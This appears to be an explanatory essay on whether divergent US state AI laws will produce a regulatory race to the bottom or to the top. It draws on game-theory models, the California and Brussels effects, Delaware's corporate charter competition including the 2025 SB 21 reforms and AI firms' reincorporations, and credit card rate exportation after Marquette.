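# Will Divergent State AI Rules Drive a Race to the Bottom or a Race to the Top?

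## How competition between states can weaken or strengthen rules

Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), and most US law written specifically for AI comes from the states. State legislatures have passed laws on chatbots, the most capable models, insurers' use of AI, and the data centers that supply the computing power. These laws differ from state to state, while the firms that sell AI mostly sell it everywhere. Over time, those differences could weaken the rules or strengthen them.

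Legal scholars have debated for decades, with other industries in mind, whether competition between states weakens or strengthens rules. In a race to the bottom, states weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep firms, and they end with weaker rules than each would have chosen alone. In a race to the top, states' rules, or firms' practice nationwide, move toward the strictest state's standard. "Top" here means strictest, which is not necessarily best. Some scholars do use it to mean best, and Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, calls this division sharp. Two writers who both predict a race to the top may therefore expect quite different laws.

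### State AI law in late 2026

State legislators introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that Niparko (2026) reported in late November in *AI Regulation in 2026*. Other trackers count far fewer. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), written for New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 AI laws by July 1, plus 28 on data centers. Most legislatures had finished for the year by then, and in 2025 only 38 of the center's 159 AI laws came after July 1. Late enactments can therefore explain little of the gap, so the trackers must define "AI law" differently. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 laws for 2025, up from 99 in 2024.

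By Brennen's count, states passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 passed in the first half of 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Party control does not predict well which states have enacted AI laws. By July, 61% of states where Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers had enacted one, compared with 69% of states where Democrats hold all three.

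Only California, New York and Illinois have gone far in regulating frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which legislators usually define by the computation used to train them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these states' laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most other state activity is narrower. Fourteen states, eight of them Republican-controlled, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, and at least six new laws restrict health insurers' use of AI. Colorado cut back the broad law against algorithmic discrimination that it had passed in 2024.

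### Four predictions

*The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an essay in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, takes the pessimistic view. It argues that states have every reason to compete for AI investment, so they will either slash their rules to attract companies or use the rules to extract political favors. Its example of the latter is a hypothetical ban on storing private data in Northern Virginia, where much of the country's cloud infrastructure stands. Companies could not leave because they have already sunk their money into the buildings.

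States can compete for a company by weakening their rules only while it can still go elsewhere. Once the company has built its facilities and cannot leave, the state can extract concessions from it. The same company can therefore face both problems at different times, but only the competition to attract it is a race to the bottom.

Others expect California, the largest state, to lead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, says the state can "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also expects California's rules to have influence beyond the state, but dislikes the result. In the libertarian magazine Reason's article *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Rinehart says a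 broad AI law in California would probably become "the de facto national standard", meaning that firms would follow it across the country though no national law required it. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compares a state's policy to a laboratory experiment whose fumes have escaped the hood. Chilson's example is California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which Chilson says force national companies to re-engineer their products.

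Both the hopeful and the fearful predictions about California assume that its rules will spread beyond the state. They disagree about whether California writes good law, so evidence that its rules spread would support both equally.

A fourth prediction is that states will mostly not race in either direction. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labor, environmental, corporate and financial regulation and finds that real races are rare and that political pressures at home usually leave different places with different rules. The review is not about AI, but its findings are still relevant because both kinds of race depend on conditions that can be checked. The most important condition is what brings a firm under a state's law.

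### What ties a firm to a state's law

In legal terms, a connecting factor is a fact that brings a firm under a state's law. The three most important are where the firm has its legal home, where it operates, and where its users are. What a firm must do to escape a state's law differs greatly depending on which factor the law uses.

A company can incorporate in a state where it has no office. That state's law then governs relations between the company's shareholders and managers wherever it does business, which is how Delaware became the legal home of so many large companies. Changing the state of incorporation takes votes and paperwork, but no employees have to move.

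A law that attaches to operations covers what a firm does in the state, such as running a data center, testing a self-driving car, or employing engineers. To escape the law, the firm has to do that activity somewhere else. This may cost very little if the facility has not been built yet, but for a finished data center it may cost nearly the whole investment.

A state can protect people within its borders by regulating every company that serves them, wherever the company is based. California's AI laws work this way, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), which cites two of them. One applies to bots' communications with "persons in California", and the other to AI systems that are "publicly accessible in California" and have more than a million monthly users. A developer in Austin or London has the same duties as one in San Francisco, so a firm would have to stop serving Californians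 to avoid these laws, and moving its head office would not be enough.

The connecting factor determines whether a firm can gain from forum-shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, operate, launch or sue in order to come under the law it prefers. It also helps in assessing Rinehart's prediction, which he bases on the number of AI companies headquartered in California and the size of the state's market. If a state's law applies because a firm has users there, only the size of the market supports the prediction. If it applies because a firm has its headquarters there, the concentration of headquarters in California supports the prediction only weakly, because firms can move them. Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* (2024) gets this distinction about right. It notes that a company can take its self-driving cars out of a state whose rules it dislikes,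 but that in most cases no one can simply remove a large language model from a state.

A firm that cannot escape a law by moving may still be able to bargain with investments it can place elsewhere. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that the technology industry disciplines regulators by exploiting differences between jurisdictions, and this might work even against a law that covers a state's users wherever the company is located. For example, a company could tell legislators that it will build its next data center in a neighboring state unless they soften a chatbot bill. Building elsewhere would not free the company from the bill, so the threat is less believable than a threat to leave over an unwelcome tax. But the legislators might care more about losing the data center than about the bill.

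### The states' choice, with numbers

A small model shows the exact role of the connecting factor. Two states each choose a strict rule or a lax one, and each gets a payoff that sums up everything its legislators care about: protection for residents, jobs, and tax revenue. All the numbers in this model, and in the models of firms below, are illustrative rather than measured.

| Connecting factor | The state's own rule | Payoff if the rival is strict | Payoff if the rival is lax |
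|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can escape by moving | Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Firms can escape by moving | Lax | 4 | 1 |
| The law follows users | Strict | 3 | 3 |
| The law follows users | Lax | 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that firms can escape strict rules by moving. If the rival state is strict, a state gets 3 by being strict too, but 4 by being lax, because the rival's firms move in. If the rival is lax, a state gets 0 by being strict, because its firms leave, and 1 by being lax, because they stay. Each state does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both choose lax rules and get 1, even though they would have had 3 each if both had stayed strict. Neither can improve the outcome by changing only its own rules. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a pure race to the bottom.

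If each state's law instead covers any firm that serves its residents, wherever the firm is based, a strict state gets 3 whatever its rival does, because firms gain nothing by moving to the other state. A lax state gets only 1 against a lax rival, since its residents go without protection and it attracts no firms in return. Against a strict rival it gets 2, because some firms will follow the rival's rule everywhere, which protects the lax state's residents too. Each state now does better with strict rules whatever its rival does, so both choose them and get 3.

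The states' preferences for jobs and protection are the same in both halves of the table. Only the firms' ability to escape the law differs, and that is enough to reverse the direction of the race.

The model leaves out a good deal. Legislators may think a strict rule is wrong, in which case they will not score it at 3. The 2 in the bottom row is right only if firms choose to follow the strict rule outside the state that wrote it, and that choice depends on their own costs.

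### The firm's choice, with numbers

Suppose a firm sells one AI product nationwide, and a large state passes a strict rule that applies to users in that state. The firm can follow the rule everywhere, which costs 5. It can offer different versions or user rights in different states, known as product splitting, which costs 8: 2 to comply in the strict state and 6 to build, test and maintain two versions and determine where each user is. Or it can leave the state and lose its customers there, which costs 12. Following the rule everywhere is cheapest, so the firm also applies it to users in the other forty-nine states, even though their legislatures never voted on it.

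Small changes in the costs produce different answers.

| Situation | Follow everywhere | Split the product | Leave the state | Move out of the rule's reach | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 12 | Not possible | Follow everywhere |
| Splitting is cheap | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 12 | Not possible | Split |
| The rule is four times as costly | 20 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 12 | Not possible | Leave |
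| Moving defeats the rule | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 | Move |

When running two versions costs a firm less than 3, the firm follows the strict rule only in the strict state. A firm that already knows each user's location and only has to switch a warning label on or off is probably in this position.

In this model, stricter rules spread less far, which partly answers the fear that California will impose ruinous law on everyone. If the cost of compliance is multiplied by *k*, following the rule everywhere costs 5*k*, splitting the product costs 2*k* + 6, and leaving still costs 12. The firm therefore follows the rule everywhere while *k* is below 2, splits the product when *k* is between 2 and 3, and leaves when *k* is above 3. Moderate rules go national, while severe ones apply only in the state that passed them or drive the product out. But if the product cannot be split, the firm follows the rule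 everywhere until *k* reaches 2.4, so a rule more than twice as burdensome as the original could still govern the whole country.

In the last row, the rule applies to something the firm can relocate at a cost of 1. The firm relocates, the strict state loses both the firm and the protection, and the two states are back in the game where the laxer state wins.

A state's size matters because it affects how much a firm loses by leaving. If leaving a small strict state costs a firm 3 and complying costs 5, the firm will leave. But if two such states adopt the same rule, leaving both costs 6 and complying still costs 5, so the firm will comply. Suppose a small state that is strict alone gets 0, because the product disappears, while two strict states get 3 each. As before, a lax state gets 2 against a strict rival and 1 against a lax one. Each state now does best by matching the other, and it should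 choose strictness only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Small states in this position have good reason to wait for a partner or to copy a law that a large state has already enacted.

### Vogel and Bradford on when strict markets lead

The political scientist David Vogel described this upward pull in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. A large state's strict rule can spread because firms follow it elsewhere too, or because other states copy it. Vogel linked the two. A producer that wants to sell in a big, rich market has to meet that market's standard. Having paid to do so, it has a reason to want its competitors elsewhere to pay too, so it may stop opposing strict rules in other places or even lobby for them. Vogel called the result a "ratcheting upward of regulatory standards in competing political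 jurisdictions" (quoted in Magnuson).

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article on how European Union rules come to govern firms worldwide, the legal scholar Anu Bradford sets out the conditions more fully, listing five that each affect the firm's calculation.

The first factor is market size, which determines the cost of leaving (the 12 in the starting case). California has roughly an eighth of the American population and a larger share of the country's technology business, so the cost of leaving it is high for most AI firms.

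A strict market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the skill and legal power to enforce its rules. The model above assumed that a firm either obeys or leaves, but a firm could also stay and ignore the rule. If the penalty is 20 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, ignoring the rule costs 2 on average, less than the 5 it costs to comply. A rule that isn't enforced is unlikely to change what firms do in that state or anywhere else.

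Bradford's next condition is that the jurisdiction prefers strict rules. A large market with lax rules gives firms no reason to change what they do elsewhere. Texas and Florida are big enough to matter to any AI firm, but if their laws are permissive, the firm can follow California's stricter rules in all three states.

The rule must also regulate an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot easily move to avoid the rule. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they live, with capital, which moves easily. How elastic the target is therefore depends on the law's connecting factor. A law that applies based on where users live has an inelastic target, whereas one that applies based on where a company is incorporated has about the most elastic target possible.

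Finally, the firm's product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that following one standard everywhere is cheaper than following several, whether for legal, technical or economic reasons. In the model, this is the cost of 6 for running two versions. Of the five conditions, this one probably varies most from one AI rule to another. A duty concerning training or testing is hard to confine to one state, because a developer trains and tests a model once and then sells it in every state. But a developer can vary what a chatbot displays according to the user's address.

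Bradford's conditions fit a single strict market, but American AI law has several. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains that definitions, obligations and enforcement standards vary across state lines. The group has an interest in making the burden sound heavy, but the difficulty is real. When two states' duties merely add up, a firm can follow both sets everywhere. When they conflict, neither state's rule can serve as the national one, and the firm has to split its product or leave one of the states. In Reason's article, Rinehart warns of "redundant and potentially contradictory requirements" in New York's frontier-model law. Redundant requirements would raise compliance costs, but a firm could still follow them nationwide.

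### The case that competition is efficient

Many economists and lawyers would dispute the assumption, made so far, that two lax states are worse off than two strict ones. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout pointed out that people who can move between towns choose the mix of taxes and services they like best. Towns that offer a poor bargain lose residents. People show what they want by where they live, so no central planner has to find out. Tiebout's towns end up different from one another, and those differences are the benefit.

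The law professor Richard Revesz applied the idea to pollution in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). A state that admits a factory gains jobs and tax revenue but gets dirtier air. If it weighs the gains against the harm, it will relax its rules only until relaxing them further would do more harm than good. A state with more people downwind or a stronger preference for clean air will stop sooner. Industry then goes where it does the least damage for the value it brings, which is an efficient allocation rather than a race. Revesz also argued that if states are so desperate for factories that they will sacrifice clean air, the usual remedy of a federal pollution standard will only lead them to sacrifice something else, such as tax revenue or workers' safety.

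Applied to the table of payoffs, the objection is that the conclusion is built into the numbers. The table gives two lax states 1 each, but if their legislators chose laxity because the firms' benefits outweighed the harm, the payoff might as well be 3. To restore the dilemma, one has to explain what goes wrong in the weighing. Perhaps legislators take credit for the jobs while the harm appears after they have left office, or perhaps a few very large firms can play states against each other. Swire responded to the critics on environmental law in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996). He granted that they had made cogent points but argued that competition among the states would still fail in significant ways if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

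The efficiency argument relies on Tiebout's explicit assumption that what one community does has no effect on the others, which is a weak assumption for AI. A state that hosts an AI developer collects taxes on its payroll and property, while most of the people its models affect live elsewhere. If the state's rules are lax, nearly all of the harm falls on people outside the state, and the state leaves that harm out when it weighs the gains against the harm. Revesz's reasoning holds up better for a data center's noise and water use, which affect the state that allowed it to be built.

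Laws that apply wherever a product is used have an advantage when an AI product harms people outside the developer's home state. The state where those people live can regulate the product's use there without persuading the developer's home state to act. But it cannot keep the costs of that regulation within its borders, which is Rinehart and Chilson's complaint about California. Both harms and regulatory costs can therefore spill across state lines, and anyone who wants to stop only one of these spillovers has to show that it is the larger.

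### How often states have actually raced

Theory allows for a race in either direction, so historical evidence matters. According to Carruthers and Lamoreaux, a regulatory race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments to design their rules to influence those moves. In the research they reviewed, both conditions were rarely met. Much more often, political pressure within each jurisdiction produced a varied pattern of rules that resembled Tiebout's sorting. When rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonization or imitation than competition for firms.

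The review's two conditions apply well to AI, even though it predates every AI law on the books and an AI developer is more mobile than a steelworks. A law that applies based on where users are removes a developer's reason to move, so the first condition fails however mobile the developer is. Both conditions seem more likely to hold for data centers, because a new one can be built almost anywhere and, as Brennen observes, state legislation on them did little for fifteen years except grant tax incentives.

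In 2026, states have often copied one another's AI rules. Most of the year's new companion-chatbot laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025. Disruptive Competition Project's *Halfway Through 2026* (2026), from the same trade group that complains of inconsistent rules, describes legislative ideas spreading rapidly across state lines and changing as lawmakers adapt them to local priorities. Such copying can spread strict or weak rules to many states without any firm changing its product first.

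Magnuson thinks copying is the main dynamic among states, and that it draws them toward the middle rather than either extreme. A legislature that adopts a common rule can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies like the rule because they already know it, and it makes the state's system compatible with its neighbors'. A mainstream rule is also less likely to provoke Congress. Magnuson sees drawbacks in this outcome, since a mediocre rule that many states share can crowd out a better one that few have tried, and legislatures that copy run fewer experiments.

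Federal pressure may also have shaped state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws. It exempted subjects including child safety and data centers from its plans for federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. State legislation then shifted toward those subjects in 2026. Brennen suspects the order had some influence but adds that both topics would probably have drawn attention anyway. If federal pressure did steer the states, neither firms nor California caused some of the convergence in state laws, and a count of similar laws will overstate how far either race has gone.

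Even the textbook example of a race to the bottom is in doubt. New Jersey began selling permissive company charters to out-of-state businesses in 1889, and writers have since cited the competition that followed as proof that states will undercut one another. Lamoreaux reports in *Antitrust Regulation* that a survey with Carruthers found few real races, which surprised them both, and calls the New Jersey story "to say the least, overstated".

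## Corporate charters and credit cards, where firms choose their law

Delaware copied New Jersey's permissive corporation law in 1899 and became the leading legal home for large companies after New Jersey tightened its own law in 1913. Almost 70% of Fortune 500 companies had Delaware charters in early 2024, as Mekelburg reported in *Why Elon Musk Moved SpaceX’s Incorporation from Delaware to Texas* (2024). Most of these companies have their headquarters and nearly all their employees elsewhere.

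Firms can choose their corporate law because the law of the state where they incorporate governs relations between managers and shareholders, a principle known as the internal affairs rule. That law determines how shareholders elect directors, when they can sue those directors, and what directors must do before they approve a merger. Courts in other states follow the rule too, so a California judge who hears a dispute between a Delaware company's shareholders and its board will normally apply Delaware law. The usual justification is that a company cannot hold one board election under fifty sets of rules.

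The rule does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders. A Delaware company with a factory in Ohio has to obey Ohio's pollution and labor laws. Not all states accept the rule completely, either. A California statute applies parts of the state's own corporate law to some unlisted companies that do most of their business there and have mostly Californian shareholders. In 2005 an investor relied on that statute to demand a separate vote on the merger of a Delaware company, Examen. Delaware's Supreme Court refused, holding that only Delaware law applied.

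### What Delaware earns from charters

Delaware charges each corporation an annual franchise tax for keeping its charter there. The tax is based on the company's shares or assets and is capped at $200,000, or $250,000 for the largest companies, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data* (2026). It brought in $1.324 billion in fiscal year 2025. *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026), from the state's revenue forecasters, DEFAC, estimates that it brought in $1.338 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. DEFAC also expected $575 million from a separate annual tax on limited liability companies and partnerships, and $185 million from filing fees.

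The total is about $2.1 billion, or roughly $2,000 for each of Delaware's one million or so residents. Spotlight Delaware (2026) puts it at about a third of state revenue, collected from 2.28 million registered entities, and reports that the money has long been the stated reason Delaware has no sales tax. The franchise tax alone is closer to a fifth of revenue. Delaware would need new taxes to replace a loss of this size, which would barely affect California's budget.

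### Does the competition hurt shareholders?

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware was leading a "race for the bottom". Managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the company's franchise taxes has to please them, and Cary thought Delaware did this by cutting back shareholders' protections. He found that both the state's statute and its court decisions favored management. He proposed federal minimum standards for large companies, which would leave states nothing to gain by setting weaker ones.

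Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked the investors who buy shares. Suppose a founder wants to sell a company worth $100 million, and a lax state's law would let whoever runs the company divert $2 million to themselves. Investors who understand this will pay only $98 million. The founder bears the loss and so has a reason to pick a stricter state. Managers of companies that are already public have a reason too, because a low share price makes it expensive to raise capital and invites a takeover, after which the new owners may fire them. If Winter is right, states compete by offering the law that makes companies most valuable.

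Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985) offered an explanation of why companies pick Delaware in particular. Romano found that companies tended to move their charters shortly before a large transaction, such as a public offering or a series of acquisitions, and that their share prices tended to rise around the move. They chose Delaware for its large body of precedent and for judges who hear little except business cases. But they also needed assurance that the state wouldn't make its law worse later. Romano argued that Delaware depends too heavily on franchise tax revenue to risk this, and that its constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers to change the corporation law.

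In *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992), Lucian Bebchuk accepted part of Winter's argument but showed where it fails. If the founder of the $100 million company has sold 80% of the shares but still runs it, diverting $2 million costs the founder only $400,000 through the fall in value of the remaining 20%, for a gain of $1.6 million. Shareholders normally have to approve a move to a laxer state, but managers decide when to propose one and can combine it with something that shareholders want. Bebchuk also pointed out that states can weaken market discipline. Most states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder, and a manager who is safe from takeover has less reason to worry about the share price. Competition also gives states no reason to protect creditors or anyone else who has no say in where the company incorporates.

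### What the studies of firm value found

Robert Daines tested the argument with market prices in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001). He compared more than 4,000 exchange-traded companies from 1981 to 1996 by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to what it would cost to replace its assets. After controlling for factors such as size, industry, profitability and investment opportunities, he found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, by up to about 5% depending on the year. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which fits Winter's account.

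Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) used a similar method but extended the data to 2002 and separated companies by size. Small Delaware companies were worth 2% to 3% more than small companies incorporated elsewhere between 1991 and 1996, but not after that. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no Delaware advantage in any year.

These findings weakly support a race to the top. They also fit poorly with Cary's argument, which implies that Delaware companies should be worth less than others, since neither study found that they were. But comparing Delaware with other states cannot settle the question, because if competition had worsened corporate law equally in all fifty states, Delaware companies would look no worse than the rest. Companies also choose where to incorporate, and those that choose Delaware may differ from others in ways that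 the studies' controls miss.

### Who Delaware competes with

All of this assumes that states compete for charters, which Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar denied in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002). They reasoned that a state seeking public companies' charters would tax those companies in a way that made each new charter profitable, and would build a specialized business court. Apart from Delaware, they found almost no state making a serious effort to do either. Many states collected trivial fees or based their franchise taxes on the business a company did in the state, so the company would owe the tax wherever it was chartered. In their view, Delaware had a near-monopoly, and other states changed their corporate law mainly because local lawyers and companies asked them to.

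Mark Roe's *Delaware's Competition* (2003) identified a different rival, the federal government. Congress can take over any part of corporate law, and the SEC can take over much of it, so Delaware's lawmakers and judges have to keep both satisfied. Roe's examples include the buyouts of minority shareholders that caused a scandal in the 1970s. Delaware's Supreme Court tightened the law on such buyouts in 1977, as the SEC considered its own rules and Cary's call for federal standards gained support. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set national rules for audit committees and loans to executives in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

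If Roe is right, the threat of congressional action limits how far the race can go in either direction. A state that sells charters can be only as lax as Congress will tolerate. That depends on who controls Congress, so the pressure Delaware felt in 1977 may be much weaker when the federal government itself wants less regulation.

### The Tesla case and Delaware's new law

Kahan and Kamar's description held up well for about two decades but fits less well now. The immediate cause was a lawsuit over Elon Musk's pay. A shareholder with nine Tesla shares challenged Musk's 2018 compensation plan, initially valued at around $56 billion. In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialized business court, canceled the plan. It held that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had failed to show that the plan was entirely fair to the company, as O'Connell recounts in *Delaware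 Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package* (2025). Musk had already moved two companies from Delaware to Nevada in 2023. SpaceX moved to Texas in February 2024, and Tesla followed in June.

The Delaware General Assembly responded with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), which the governor signed on March 25. Three of its changes matter here. The first is to who counts as a controlling stockholder. A person with less than half the votes now counts only if they have a right to pick most of the board, or if they hold at least a third of the votes and have both managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority holder's. Musk held about 22% of Tesla, which is below the one-third threshold.

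SB 21 also makes it easier for a controlling stockholder to do business with the company. Delaware's courts used to review such a deal for fairness unless both independent directors and the other shareholders had approved it. Under the new law, either approval is enough, except when the controller is taking the company private. Shareholders who want to inspect a company's records before suing now mostly get formal documents, such as minutes and board materials, so they will find it harder to obtain executives' emails.

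Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, writes that business groups and officials supporting the law emphasized keeping Delaware's position as the leading corporate home and "safeguarding associated franchise revenues". A shareholder of Clearway Energy argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power away from the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument on February 27, 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). In December 2025, the same court had reinstated Musk's 2018 pay plan. It ruled that canceling the plan was the wrong remedy because nobody could return the parties to their earlier positions, and it awarded $1 to the shareholder who had challenged the plan, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package*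 (2025).

SB 21 looks like a step in a race to the bottom. After companies left, the legislature cut back shareholders' rights to sue, with the stated aim of stopping others from leaving. But shareholders may not be worse off. Winter would say that many weak lawsuits also cost shareholders money, so a state that discourages them may raise the value of its companies.

### What Nevada and Texas offer

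Nevada's main selling point is that judges have less discretion. Delaware's business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith and on good information, comes from court decisions, while Nevada has written the presumption into statute. To win damages from a Nevada director, a shareholder must overcome that presumption and then prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. In Nevada, only holders of at least 15% of the stock have the inspection right that Delaware gives to any shareholder with a proper purpose. This summary comes from *We're Leaving Delaware, And We Think You Should Consider Leaving Too* (Ramaswamy, Hill and McKinley, 2025), which promotes Nevada but describes specific provisions.

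Incorporation in Nevada is also cheap. Anderson's *The race for corporate America* (2026) reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals told its shareholders it pays $200,000 a year in Delaware franchise fees and would pay $650 in Nevada.

In 2025, Texas wrote its business judgment rule into statute. It also let public companies require a shareholder to own up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. The Tesla plaintiff, who held nine shares, could not have sued under such a rule. Reincorporation Tracker, an unsigned website, listed seven companies, including Tesla, that had adopted the threshold by the end of April 2026.

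The two states want different things from the companies they attract. David Berger, a lawyer who advises corporate boards, told Anderson that Texas hopes companies will bring some of their operations along with their charters, and many of the large companies that chose Texas already had their headquarters there. The Texas franchise tax is part of the reason. It depends on business done in the state, so a company that operates in Texas owes it wherever it incorporates, and incorporating in Delaware adds a second tax. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman make this point in the paper that Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026) summarizes. They suggest treating the Delaware tax as a perpetual payment, which makes it look large enough to justify the cost of moving for a sizable group of companies.

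### How many companies have left

The most careful count is Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*, which tracks public companies worth at least $250 million. From January 2024 to July 1, 2026, 33 of them left Delaware and five moved in. The departures equal less than 1% of the about 3,600 US-headquartered companies of that size on the two main exchanges. But the pace has picked up, with 12 leaving in the first half of 2026, compared with 21 in the previous two years. Some of the increase is seasonal, because shareholder votes are usually held in spring. All 12 moved after SB 21, and 11 of them after both of the Delaware Supreme Court's rulings.

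New companies matter more to Delaware in the long run, but estimates of its share of initial public offerings conflict. Analysis Group puts the share at 77% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, while Edwards and Chatman give 61.8% for 2025. Analysis Group counts only companies with a US charter, and Delaware's secretary of state told the forecasting council that most of the offerings the state missed went to foreign jurisdictions, particularly in the Caribbean. If Edwards and Chatman include companies chartered abroad, that could explain much of the gap. In that case, Delaware has lost more new listings to the Caribbean than to Texas and Nevada.

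The departures have cost Delaware very little so far. Even if all 33 companies had paid the $250,000 maximum, the state would have lost $8.25 million a year, about 0.6% of its franchise tax. Legislators changed the law to protect this revenue when the state had lost almost none of it. They may have been right to worry. Delaware's position depends on lawyers and investors treating it as the obvious choice, and a former state finance secretary told the council that two years of flat franchise revenue during a strong stock market were "totally unprecedented".

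The shareholder votes bear on Bebchuk's argument. In six of the twelve departures in early 2026, a single shareholder held more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell had 78% of the votes at Dell Technologies, so other shareholders could not have blocked its move to Texas. In such cases, the person shareholders are most likely to sue chooses the law that will govern the suit. The votes at widely held companies were much closer. FirstCash got 54% for its move to Texas, and Archer Aviation's shareholders rejected one. *DExit* (2026), an article on TheCorporateCounsel.net, found that two of three widely held companies that proposed a move to Texas in 2026 won approval. Some investors who could have rejected a move therefore agreed to weaker rights, which is hard to reconcile with Cary's account of managers imposing the change on them.

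### AI companies and their investors

According to the law firm Foley, most companies that proposed to leave between January 2024 and March 2026 were founder-led or controlled technology firms, including AI firms. Their reasons have been the same as those of the other companies.

Andreessen Horowitz, which calls itself the largest venture capital firm in the country and has invested heavily in AI, announced in July 2025 that it was moving its main business from Delaware to Nevada. Ramaswamy and colleagues, writing for the firm, complained that the Court of Chancery had brought "an unprecedented level of subjectivity" into its decisions and seemed biased against startup founders. They hoped the move would reassure founders who feared investors would object to a Nevada charter. They also said that SB 21's safe harbor does not cover private companies such as startups, but the statute's protections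 apply to any corporation. Only an extra presumption that directors are independent is limited to listed companies.

Tempus AI, a Chicago health technology company, proposed reincorporating in Nevada three days after Delaware's governor signed SB 21. Its board cited Nevada's "statute-focused legal environment" and the growing number of costly and weaker suits in Delaware, according to National Law Review's *Tempus Fugit Ad Nevada* (2025).

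Musk's AI developer, xAI, was chartered in Nevada from the start. In January 2026 it agreed to merge with SpaceX, which went public that June as a Texas corporation. SpaceX used its Texas charter to limit shareholder suits. Its bylaws bar shareholder class actions and send most federal securities fraud claims to arbitration, and only a shareholder with at least 3% of the stock can bring a derivative suit. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) valued a 3% stake at roughly $37 billion. At the offering's $1.77 trillion valuation, it would be worth about $53 billion.

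Other AI companies have stayed with Delaware, the default. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, went public in 2026 with a Delaware charter, and Delaware's secretary of state says the standard documents for venture capital investments still require Delaware law. None of the companies that moved gave a state's AI law as a reason, and a new charter would not have exempted them from one.

### How credit card lenders came to choose their law

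Corporate law protects shareholders, who may have a vote on whether the company moves to another state's law. In the credit card industry, firms could choose the law that protected their customers.

In the 1970s most states had usury laws that capped interest on consumer loans. Minnesota capped interest on bank credit cards at 12%, while Nebraska allowed 18% on balances below $1,000. The First National Bank of Omaha offered cards to Minnesotans at Nebraska's rates, and a Minneapolis bank, Marquette, sued. Marquette was charging a $10 annual fee to make up for the low cap, and the Omaha bank charged no fee.

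The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Omaha bank in *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978). The National Bank Act, a federal law from the 1860s, lets a nationally chartered bank charge the interest allowed in the state where it is "located". The Court held that a bank is located in its home state even when it lends by mail to people in other states. It acknowledged that the ruling would make state usury laws harder to enforce, and said that requests to change the law should go to Congress. Lawyers call it rate exportation when a bank charges out-of-state customers the interest its home state allows.

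Citibank soon had a strong reason to use the decision. New York capped its card rates at 18% on small balances and 12% on larger ones, while inflation pushed the bank's borrowing costs above those rates. South Dakota repealed its caps in 1980. Federal law at the time kept a bank holding company from opening a bank in another state without that state's permission, so South Dakota's legislature also passed a law giving that permission. Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls and brought hundreds of jobs. New York loosened its caps later in 1980, but too late to keep Citibank's card business.

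Delaware followed in February 1981 with the Financial Center Development Act, which removed limits on card interest and lowered the tax rate on large banks' profits. In return, each out-of-state bank that set up there had to hire at least 100 people. Several large New York banks came. Delaware's bank tax still raises around $100 million a year, according to DEFAC, though only part of that comes from cards.

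Other states then had little to gain from their caps, which held back local banks while out-of-state banks lent to the same residents at higher rates. Many states raised or removed their caps during the 1980s, and those that survived no longer protected most cardholders. In 1980, Congress had extended rate exportation to federally insured state-chartered banks, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that late fees count as interest, so banks could export those too.

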